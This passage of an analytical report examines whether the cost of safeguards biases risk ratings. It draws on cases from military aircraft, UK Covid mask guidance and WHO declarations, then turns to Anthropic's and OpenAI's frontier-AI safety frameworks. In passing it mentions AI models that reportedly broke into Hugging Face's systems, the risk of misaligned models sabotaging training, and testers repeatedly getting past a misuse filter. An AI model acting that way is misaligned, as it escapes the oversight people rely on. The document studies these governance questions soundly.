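An organisation's estimates seem to depend more on whether a high estimate brings it money or takes it away than on how cautious it generally is. The same air force could underrate a fault in its own aircraft, which it would have to repair from its own budget, and overrate an enemy's missiles, which could bring it more funding, as the simple reporting model predicts. In the Marine Corps, commanders in Iraq faced the mines and did not have to find the money, while officials at home had other vehicles to pay for. As one would expect, the commanders showed more urgency, although the two groups may have agreed about the danger.

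Of the four cases, only the missile gap involved estimates that clearly differed in the direction that suited most of the services. In the other three, officials postponed a repair, neglected an assessment or let a request lapse. An organisation with those options can avoid an expense without stating a lower risk. AI safety frameworks leave developers fewer such options, because a model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards before release and senior approval is not meant to replace them. Pressure on the rating itself could therefore be stronger at an AI developer than in the V-22 programme.

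These cases can't show how often each kind of error occurs. Investigators examined the Nimrod and the Osprey because people had died. If a programme overrates a hazard, it may pay for an unnecessary repair, but there is no crash and rarely a public inquiry.

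## Public-health preparedness: protective equipment and emergency declarations

Health agencies also make risk judgements that trigger large expenses. When British authorities classify a pathogen as a high consequence infectious disease (HCID), hospitals have to send patients to specialist centres and give staff the strongest protective equipment. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency, governments send money and staff, but some also close their borders to affected countries or stop importing from them.

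An agency that cannot bear these consequences can say so. It might tell nurses that a better mask would halve their risk but that there are too few to go round, which makes it clear that the decision was based on the shortage. If it has only ordinary masks and so tells nurses that these protect them equally well, it has lowered its risk estimate to fit its supply. The difference matters because nurses who know they are poorly protected can keep their distance, open a window or look for a better mask themselves.

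### Eye protection for an influenza pandemic

The British government set up a stockpile of protective equipment after the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. Nervtag, the government's expert committee on new respiratory viruses, was one of two bodies that advised on its contents, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* on the buying of medical equipment (Hallett, 2026).

Nervtag originally recommended eye protection, either visors or safety glasses, for all hospital, community, ambulance and social care staff in close contact with pandemic flu patients, because there was evidence that people could catch the virus through their eyes. *Coronavirus* (Merrick, 2020) describes minutes from June 2017, seen by the Guardian, in which a health official objected to "the very large incremental cost". The health department feared that protective equipment would cost four to six times as much,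 with "a very low likelihood of cost-benefit". According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *safety too expensive* (Socialism Or Your Money Back, 2020), the department asked Nervtag to clarify its advice "in light of the costings". Nervtag then recommended buying only enough for "exceptional usage" in higher-risk circumstances.

The department could have had a good case for not buying eye protection. Suppose the existing equipment cost £20 million, so that eye protection would have added £60–100 million. If the equipment lasts five years and the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, there is a 14% chance that anyone will use it before it expires. On average, the government would spend about £420–710 million on eye protection for each pandemic in which staff wore it. A minister could fully accept that the virus infects people through their eyes and still refuse to spend that much.

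So the official's objection was openly about cost. But the same experts judged the danger and rewrote the recommendation, and a hospital manager who saw only the final version might have concluded that ordinary close contact posed little danger to the eyes. The minutes are good evidence that cost changed the advice, but they don't show that Nervtag's members changed their minds about how flu spreads. Merrick reports no new evidence that would have given them a reason to.

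The department later defended considering cost-effectiveness and argued that the science had not supported a vast increase in spending on masks with integrated eye protection. That argument does not address separate safety glasses, which Nervtag would have accepted and which might have been cheaper.

The dispute returned in 2020, when the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, wanted eye protection and gowns for all healthcare workers, as WHO recommended. Public Health England replied that clinicians and other experts had contributed to its guidance, and that doctors should assess for themselves whether they needed eye protection, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). Northern Ireland's stockpile had no eye protection by March 2020. Some of the goggles the government distributed dated from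 2009 and failed safety standards. Experts had advised replacing them, but officials considered this too expensive, according to Channel 4's *government warns hospitals and carers millions of eye protection goggles failed safety*.

Hallett mainly criticizes the stockpile because the department and its advisers had planned for only one type and scale of flu pandemic. They expected a single 15-week wave and intended the equipment only for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. This was a poor estimate, but she does not attribute it to the cost of preparing for anything else. Cost had more influence on plans to refill the stockpile. The government relied on contracts for rapid delivery because they seemed cheaper than storing more equipment, but the contracts failed when every country wanted the same goods.

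### Removing Covid-19 from the high-consequence list

British officials classified Covid-19 as a high consequence infectious disease (HCID) in early January 2020 as a precaution, because early reports from Wuhan suggested that it might kill a high proportion of patients. According to an expert report on infection control for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Public Health England then adapted its guidance for MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, and told staff to wear FFP3 respirators whenever they were in a room with a possible case. FFP3 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter out aerosols, the tiny particles that can linger in the air.

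The rules for high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs) suited a disease with only a few cases. The specialist centres had 14 beds for airborne diseases, and by early March there were too many patients for those beds and the roughly 500 in other infectious disease units. Ambulance crews had to spend three hours cleaning their vehicle after each patient, according to the BBC's *Covid PPE*. British hospitals had admitted nearly 2,000 patients by 19 March, when officials removed Covid-19 from the HCID list.

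Officials gave scientific reasons for the change. The death rate was low overall, doctors had become better at recognising the disease, and there was now a reliable test. Two expert committees supported the change. One was the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, whose chair wrote to the deputy chief medical officer on 13 March that its members were unanimous. The three-sentence letter, *Classification of COVID-19 as a HCID* (Evans, 2020), contains no reasons.

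A disease with a lower death rate can still be more dangerous to the country if it infects more people. A virus that kills half of the 100 people it infects causes 50 deaths, while one that kills 1% of a million causes 10,000. The list of high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs) is mainly a way of managing diseases like the first. Some sceptics nevertheless took the decision to remove Covid-19 from the list as proof that it was not a serious threat.

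Critics suspected that the true reason for the decision was a shortage of equipment. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) asks whether officials based the decision on cost rather than clinical need. The strongest support for this suspicion is an anonymous BBC interview with a member of the dangerous pathogens committee. The member called the decision "pragmatic" and said that everyone knew the stockpile was limited, but denied that the government had applied pressure. The member answered "Possibly" when asked whether officials had used the decision as cover for weaker clinical guidance.

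If this account is right, the committee recognised that hospitals could not treat a mass outbreak under rules written for Ebola, and it did not underestimate the disease. The public explanation left out the hospitals' limits. The official reasons were also true, since Covid-19 was far less deadly than Ebola, which can kill half of those infected. Officials might have removed the label even with unlimited masks and beds. The documents don't establish why they removed it, and they contain little evidence that anyone lowered an estimate of the death rate because of cost.

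Hallett confirms that the HCID classification had increased demand for protective equipment. This gave officials a motive to remove the classification, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's infection-control experts could not tell whether the classification and the new advice on masks were directly related. They considered the two separate issues, because officials could have removed the classification and still told staff to wear respirators.

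### Masks and airborne spread

Instead, on 13 March, six days before they formally removed the label, officials issued new guidance that recommended surgical masks for staff treating Covid-19 patients on general wards. The guidance limited respirators to procedures thought to produce aerosols, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, and to some high-risk areas.

The guidance made two scientific claims: that the virus was thought to spread mainly through large droplets and contaminated surfaces, and that surgical masks and respirators had given similar protection against SARS, a related virus, with each reducing the risk of infection by up to 80%.

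There was very little evidence for the second claim. It came from a 2017 review whose direct comparison of the masks used only two small observational studies. Suppose that 10% of nurses in surgical masks catch a virus, compared with 5% of those in respirators. In a study with 50 nurses in each group, that would mean about five cases compared with two or three, a difference that usually wouldn't be statistically significant. The same review included randomised trials in which respirators prevented more respiratory infections, though not more influenza. Public Health England used more cautious wording two weeks later but did not change its recommendation.

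British officials also had older evidence that the masks were not equivalent. In 2008 the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, found that surgical masks reduced exposure to flu virus about sixfold and well-fitted respirators at least a hundredfold. Someone who would otherwise breathe in 600 particles would get 100 through a surgical mask and no more than six through a respirator. (Exposure in a laboratory isn't the same as infection on a ward, where people wear masks badly and catch viruses from colleagues at lunch.)

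Supply was a problem. In January 2020 England had 3.8 million FFP3 masks in its stockpile, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. A government analysis on 19 March predicted that some types of mask would run out in less than two weeks. The BBC reports that the health department had been "moving towards" surgical masks before the two expert committees gave their views on 13 March, and that Nervtag was told the same day that the government supported the change.

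Health officials told the National Audit Office that they had not downgraded protection to match the available supply. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the government also said that the guidance was based on expert reviews and that Public Health England had not done an economic assessment of it. This rules out a formal calculation, but people can know that masks are scarce without one. An economic assessment would also have given staff a record of how much scarcity had affected the advice.

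The EU's European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) handled the shortage more openly. On 12 March it recommended respirators as a precaution, although it did not think the virus spread mainly through the air. On 31 March it suggested that countries short of equipment keep respirators for the riskiest work, and advised other staff to wear a surgical mask "or, if available", a respirator. In July it went back to recommending respirators, with surgical masks only if respirators were short. Staff could see that supply had changed the advice, whereas staff in Britain read that surgical masks and respirators gave similar protection.

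That claim is the best evidence in the British record of a risk estimate that suited the available equipment. But there are good reasons to doubt that supply was the whole explanation. WHO also recommended surgical masks at the time. Nervtag's subcommittee had proposed much the same rules for a flu pandemic in 2016, when there was no emergency, though it considered the difficulty of fit-testing and training staff as well as the weak evidence.

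British guidance also changed little as more equipment arrived and the evidence for airborne spread grew. A July 2020 paper for the government's scientific advisers said that FFP3 respirators protected people better against aerosols, but that the evidence that this route mattered was too weak to justify wider use. That conclusion depends on how much evidence is required before recommending better protection. In December 2020 and May 2021, Public Health England's representatives argued for more caution, but the group that wrote the guidance initially kept the existing advice both times. In June 2021, it allowed respirators after a local risk assessment.

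If a shortage had been the only reason for the advice, the advice should have ended when the shortage did. But other burdens remained. Fitting a respirator takes 30 to 60 minutes per person, so fitting half a million staff would take 250,000 to 500,000 hours. Officials may also have kept believing a convenient conclusion after they no longer needed it, as Spamann's law students might have done with their clients' cases. Or they may have found the evidence unconvincing. Officials still described it as weak at the Inquiry, according to the BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*.

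Infection rates don't settle the argument either. Unions pointed out that staff on general wards, who wore surgical masks, caught the virus twice as often as staff in intensive care, who wore respirators. But intensive care units also have better ventilation. One hospital that switched its wards to respirators estimated that the change prevented 52–100% of the infections staff would otherwise have caught there, but it only compared infections before and after the switch, which can't exclude other causes.

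The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, from March 2026, calls the guidance "flawed" because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne transmission. The Inquiry recommends that future guidance assume all plausible routes are possible until there is enough evidence against them. The summary does not attribute the mistake to supply or cost. Critics in *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, published by the workplace health society BOHS, dispute the full report's treatment of surgical masks. They say that nobody at the hearings produced credible evidence that the masks matched respirators.

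The Inquiry's infection-control experts thought the limited public information left the reason for the switch unclear. They also criticised the body whose reviews informed much of the British guidance for being less transparent than others. Good practice is for one team to review the evidence and another to write the recommendations, a division that governments also adopted for food safety after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis. Writers of health guidelines may consider whether a recommendation is affordable and practical, but they are supposed to document how they did so. Without such a record in Britain, we can't tell how much of the confidence in surgical masks came from the studies and how much from the lack of anything better.

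### The Ebola declaration of 2014

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000, most of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO messages about the delay. Staff had raised the possibility of declaring an emergency in early June, two months before WHO did so. Officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, told the AP that waiting had made sense at the time because of the possible economic harm.

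This is direct evidence that cost delayed a declaration, but much weaker evidence that it lowered anyone's estimate of the danger. WHO had played down the outbreak in public that spring. When the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented at the end of March, a WHO spokesman replied that it was still relatively small. But that was defensible with about 120 cases, since no earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded a few hundred.

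The rules for declaring an emergency make it hard to separate an outbreak's severity from the effects on trade. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these emergencies, WHO's director-general has to consider the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic. WHO could therefore legitimately take trade into account. But governments and charities treat a declaration as a statement of how serious an outbreak is, so they took the lack of one to mean that this outbreak was not yet exceptional. If cases double every month, a two-month delay means four times as many patients when the response starts.

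The economic fears were realistic. Nearly a quarter of WHO's member states later imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the agency had not recommended. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, mentioned these restrictions in its 2015 report but still considered the delay unjustifiable. In June, WHO could have published its assessment of the danger and explained separately why it was not yet declaring an emergency, but it would then have had to defend the wait while people were dying.

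### The swine flu declaration of 2009

Critics had accused WHO of the opposite error five years earlier. On 11 June 2009 it declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu. The declaration triggered contracts under which some governments had agreed to buy vaccine, so manufacturers stood to gain. When the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics in the Council of Europe and elsewhere alleged that WHO had exaggerated the threat under the pharmaceutical industry's influence. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported in 2010 that scientists who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on flu drugs had received payments from companies that made those drugs.

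There was also a dispute about the definition of a pandemic. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses until the agency removed that description in May 2009. But its formal criteria for the highest pandemic phase were based on how widely a virus was spreading, not how many people it killed. When WHO declared the pandemic in June, there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. It described the pandemic as moderate and said that most patients had mild symptoms. A company could therefore profit from the declaration even if nobody had inflated the estimate of how dangerous the virus was.

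In 2011, a review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. The committee had interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives and examined internal documents. It criticised WHO, however, for failing to measure severity consistently and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic. WHO had wanted to protect the advisers from outside pressure, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

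The committee's finding doesn't rule out motivated reasoning among the advisers, but the critics had shown only that some people could gain from a high rating. Others stood to lose, and in May 2009 several governments, including Britain and Japan, urged WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic, partly because they feared unnecessary disruption. The Ebola messages are much stronger evidence, because in them officials gave the economic consequences as a reason to wait.

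## Where cost can lower an estimate inside an AI risk assessment

The swine flu dispute was partly about what counts as a pandemic. AI developers write the definitions used in their own risk ratings, and they make many other choices during an assessment. The expense of safeguards could influence any of these choices. A low rating doesn't show that it did, because a careful assessor with nothing to gain might have given the same rating.

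### Which dangers to assess

A company that leaves a danger out of its policy doesn't have to test for or protect against it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, which had covered them alongside chemical and biological ones. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the new policy doesn't explain these changes. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these dangers as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

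That explanation is plausible. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A radiological device that contaminated part of a city would be less severe than that, and the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which an AI model can't supply. The February update also added the danger of sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets, such as its successor's training. A company that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to add it.

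Cyber operations are harder to dismiss. OpenAI had rated a model High for cybersecurity less than three weeks earlier, and in July its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the two companies may simply disagree about how severe a harm has to be.

Developers can also leave dangers out of an assessment because they are expensive or hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess. OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure. A reader who sees no rating for a danger may assume it is small, though neither company's approach implies that.

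Anthropic must document in each Risk Report how it chose which threats to assess. An outsider can apply the same criteria to the threats it left out, or compare its list with other companies' lists.

### How hard to test

A tester who can't get dangerous help from a model may have found a harmless model or given up too soon. If a model completes a simulated attack in 10% of its attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests that gave the coding model 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and counted one success as a pass.

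Better testing takes staff, computing power and time before a launch. It also tends to raise a model's measured ability, so a company that wants a low result can get one by stopping the tests early. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought these gaps were unlikely to have made it substantially underestimate its models' abilities, and it began to track the gaps.

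Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, which gave its staff more time to draw out the models' abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This is a reasonable trade, although a model can now improve for longer before anyone tests it again. In the same update, Anthropic replaced a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out abilities with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, explaining that specific methods go out of date. But an outsider with access to the records could check whether a company had used 1%, whereas people can keep disagreeing about how hard attackers will try.

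OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has reached a biology threshold, which makes a low result less likely. On one test, a version of GPT-5.2 refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time. If such a model answered 45% of the questions correctly, OpenAI would treat its score as 75%.

Outsiders can also repeat a test with more time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A test that stopped after an hour would have missed the later progress.

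### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Thorough testing can still leave results unclear. Suppose assessors see a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that adds safeguards only when a model probably has this ability would add none, but if its rule were to add them unless it was 95% sure the model lacked the ability, it would have to pay for them.

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives its biology tests as an example. More research didn't resolve the matter, because more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. The outcome therefore depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic had chosen the stricter standard in 2024, reasoning that a fixed set of tests might miss new risks or be too conservative.

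Anthropic applied the safeguards even though the unclear results gave it an easy excuse not to, which is evidence against mitigation-cost bias. But by its own account, these safeguards were affordable. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping to the same standard when the safeguards were very expensive or not yet ready.

OpenAI applied two standards of evidence to GPT-5.3-Codex. It rated the model High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three main tests and OpenAI could not rule out the capability. It then considered whether the model had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This time it relied on the lack of evidence of this ability, while acknowledging that it had no robust test for it.

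The cybersecurity rating triggered safeguards against misuse that OpenAI had spent months building. As OpenAI read its framework, finding long-range autonomy would also have required safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring was not yet adequate for this.

We would expect this if cost had influenced the standard of proof, but one pair of judgements can't show that it did. OpenAI had classified autonomy as a subject for further research in April 2025, long before it assessed this model, and that earlier decision could explain the different treatment. Its monitoring also suggested that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

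A company would face less suspicion if it set one standard for all dangers in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration. A safety case does not guarantee that a hazard is rated correctly. The Nimrod aircraft had one, and the project team still rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

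### Staff judgement

When a model does well on most of the available tests, a company has to rely more on people's opinions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. The company admitted that ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

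A developer can make such an assessment by surveying the researchers who use the model. They know the work better than an outsider, but they may own shares in the company and they know which mitigations a high rating would require, which could lead them to underrate the model. A researcher who helped build it might also be proud of it and overrate it.

Suppose 5 of 20 researchers believe the model could do the job. The company could report that a large majority disagreed, or conclude that it can't rule out the ability. If it then asked only those five to explain their answers, any misunderstanding it found could only lower the rating, just as when an assessor checks only the alarming test results.

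The result can also depend on the question itself. A researcher might think the model couldn't replace a junior colleague today but could after three months of work on the software around it.

Readers could judge a survey like this if the company published the question, the number of people it asked, all the answers, and the rule it had set beforehand for interpreting them. They could also compare the result with what the company did next. If it stopped hiring junior researchers a few months later because the model was doing their work, the result was probably wrong.

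OpenAI published more test results when it ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex. In one test, the model had to find the causes of 20 past problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The test is less subjective than a survey, but outsiders can't repeat it without the company's internal code and records.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on the same day as the model's rating. Because Anthropic had already done some of the work that a high rating would have required, it had less to gain from a low one.

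### Comparison with competitors

A company can also make a risk look small by comparing its model with other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to such comparisons, some only implicitly.

| Company | Comparison in its framework as of October 2025 |
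|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might reduce the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could reduce safeguards if it confirmed that another developer's High or Critical model lacked comparable ones, but it would announce this and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security |
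| Meta | A model is critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models with downloadable weights |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to published research and existing tools |

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that their own safeguards would do less good if another company released an equally capable model without similar safeguards. That can be true, and a company that drops a safeguard for this reason hasn't necessarily lowered its risk estimate. But it may lower the estimate when it assesses how much risk its own model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and often keep their safeguards confidential. A company therefore has to guess how dangerous a competitor's model is, and it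 saves money if it guesses that the model is capable and poorly protected.

Even an accurate comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. A second unprotected model adds nothing to the risk of misuse only if attackers already know about the first one, can easily use it instead, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents are likely to increase as more people use unprotected models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%.

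Small increases can also accumulate. If ten companies each in turn accept a 10% rise in total risk as too small to matter, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Anthropic's current policy makes it harder for the company to downplay a large risk by comparing it with the risk from other developers. Anthropic has to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it also has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. Those competitors can then dispute the comparison.

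### The wording of a threshold

Two weeks after Anthropic wrote that the entry-level researcher threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, it removed that threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the February policy replaced its two thresholds for automated research with a single one, which a model meets if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. This had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold. The company no longer promises the documented case that the lower threshold would have required, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

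In April Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two years' progress in one year would be a factor of 81.

In July Anthropic ruled out another reading, under which AI tools could cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace because easy improvements were running out, and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate, and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. Under the current wording,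 a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Each of these changes either raised the threshold or ruled out an interpretation under which a model would probably have crossed it sooner. We can't infer the motive from the timing, because developers may notice a bad definition only when a model does well. But Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, so outsiders can apply the earlier wording to new models and see which would have crossed the threshold.

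When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it reinterpreted a requirement in the same document where it had to apply it. OpenAI's requirements for large-scale use inside the company of models rated High in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment, without any further condition. But the accompanying description of the risk mentions such models "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

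*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required major developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because neither substitute tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text was unambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

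The critics' reading of the list of requirements is better, but the description of the risk gives OpenAI's reading some support. OpenAI's finding on autonomy is also open to doubt, because OpenAI itself wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But OpenAI considered success on those tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so if it had only wanted to avoid the extra safeguards, it could have argued that the model was below High, and the dispute would not have arisen.

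The question returned in July after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved worked on their own for days, and that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI had been wrong about that model. Johnston thought the newer models had also reached the Critical threshold on a plain reading, but said its wording left room for dispute. Part of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

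Outsiders can look for such gaps before a model gets near a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity.

### Credit for existing safeguards

An assessor also has to decide how much a model's safeguards reduce its risk. Suppose the model's training stops 80% of attacks, a filter stops 90% and account monitoring stops half. If the three fail independently, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, of attacks succeed. But if everyone who can get past the filter can also get past the training, 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, succeed. A company that wanted to stay below 2% could pay for another safeguard, or it could assume at no cost that the existing ones fail independently.

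OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient even though testers had repeatedly got past one of them, an AI filter that checks requests and answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter needed strengthening but did not consider the gaps a reason to delay the release. It argued that ways past the safeguards are hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly block any that became public.

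How hard it is to find ways around the safeguards depends on who is looking. In one set of tests, people spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that worked consistently, an average of one per 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one in about ten hours. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded faster. An average over all testers could therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they would be against a capable attacker.

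Outsiders have little to check such a judgement against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework generally doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, because the full version contained details that could help attackers.

A company can also change the standard its safeguards have to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing it was activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. An outsider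 could not tell whether cost also played a part without knowing whether Anthropic's security could have met the old standard that month.

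## What AI developers did when a costly rating was near

Outsiders usually have to guess whether cost influenced such choices, but Holden Karnofsky has described the pressure from inside Anthropic. He helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the redesign of its policy. In February 2026 he wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

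Karnofsky was describing the levels above ASL-3, which involved protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that a model would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. He thought a high rating could badly damage the company and would do the public little good.

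Preparing for ASL-3 had been different. Karnofsky recalls urgency and focus, and says that researchers prioritized better misuse filters largely because the policy required them. So the prospect of a high rating pushed staff to build a safeguard when they realistically could, and to rate the risk lower when they couldn't. This is what one would expect if the difficulty of mitigation influenced risk estimates.

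Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he felt it himself and the admission doesn't flatter his employer. He did have a reason to emphasise the pressure, since he was defending a new policy meant to relieve it. His account is weaker evidence of the pressure's effects, which he may underestimate, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments did.

A series of decisions can be biased even if each one is reasonable. If ten decisions could each reasonably go either way, an assessor with no preference would choose the less costly rating in all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

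### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic accepted the cost of a high rating for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

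The safeguards took a lot of work. By Karnofsky's account, staff had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, make them cheap enough to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner companies that offered the models to use the same filters. They also had to decide which customers to exempt from the filters' restrictions. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

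But Anthropic had done much of this work before it had to rate the model. It had expected that a model released soon after Sonnet 3.7 might need the safeguards, and says it wanted to be ready beforehand. A low rating can't recover money that a company has already spent. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million in total, and $70 million of this was spent on development before the tests. A low rating then saves only $30 million. In the simple reporting model, with the same penalty for distortion as before, the range of beliefs an assessor would hide would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 5.5.

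Anthropic's decision to narrow the security standard eight days before the announcement is harder to defend. Anthropic calls it a minor revision to a footnote. Critics objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. They also pointed out that the exclusion covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees that was.

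Karnofsky's account suggests that, on the stricter reading of the old wording, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or admit that it had missed its own standard. Some people at the company believed that the standard required security against sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not, and he thinks Anthropic probably met the standard as they read it, even without some of the measures it had added.

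This is evidence that cost influenced the standard, not the estimate of what Opus 4 could do. But the company's defence, that these employees hardly affected the risk, is also a risk estimate. It may be correct, because a terrorist would find it easier to get around a filter than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it had made the argument months earlier, when no model was waiting for release.

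Anthropic also said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that its May 2025 policy still did not publicly define it. Without a public definition, outsiders could not tell how much the company was saving by stopping at ASL-3.

### OpenAI's rating of Astra

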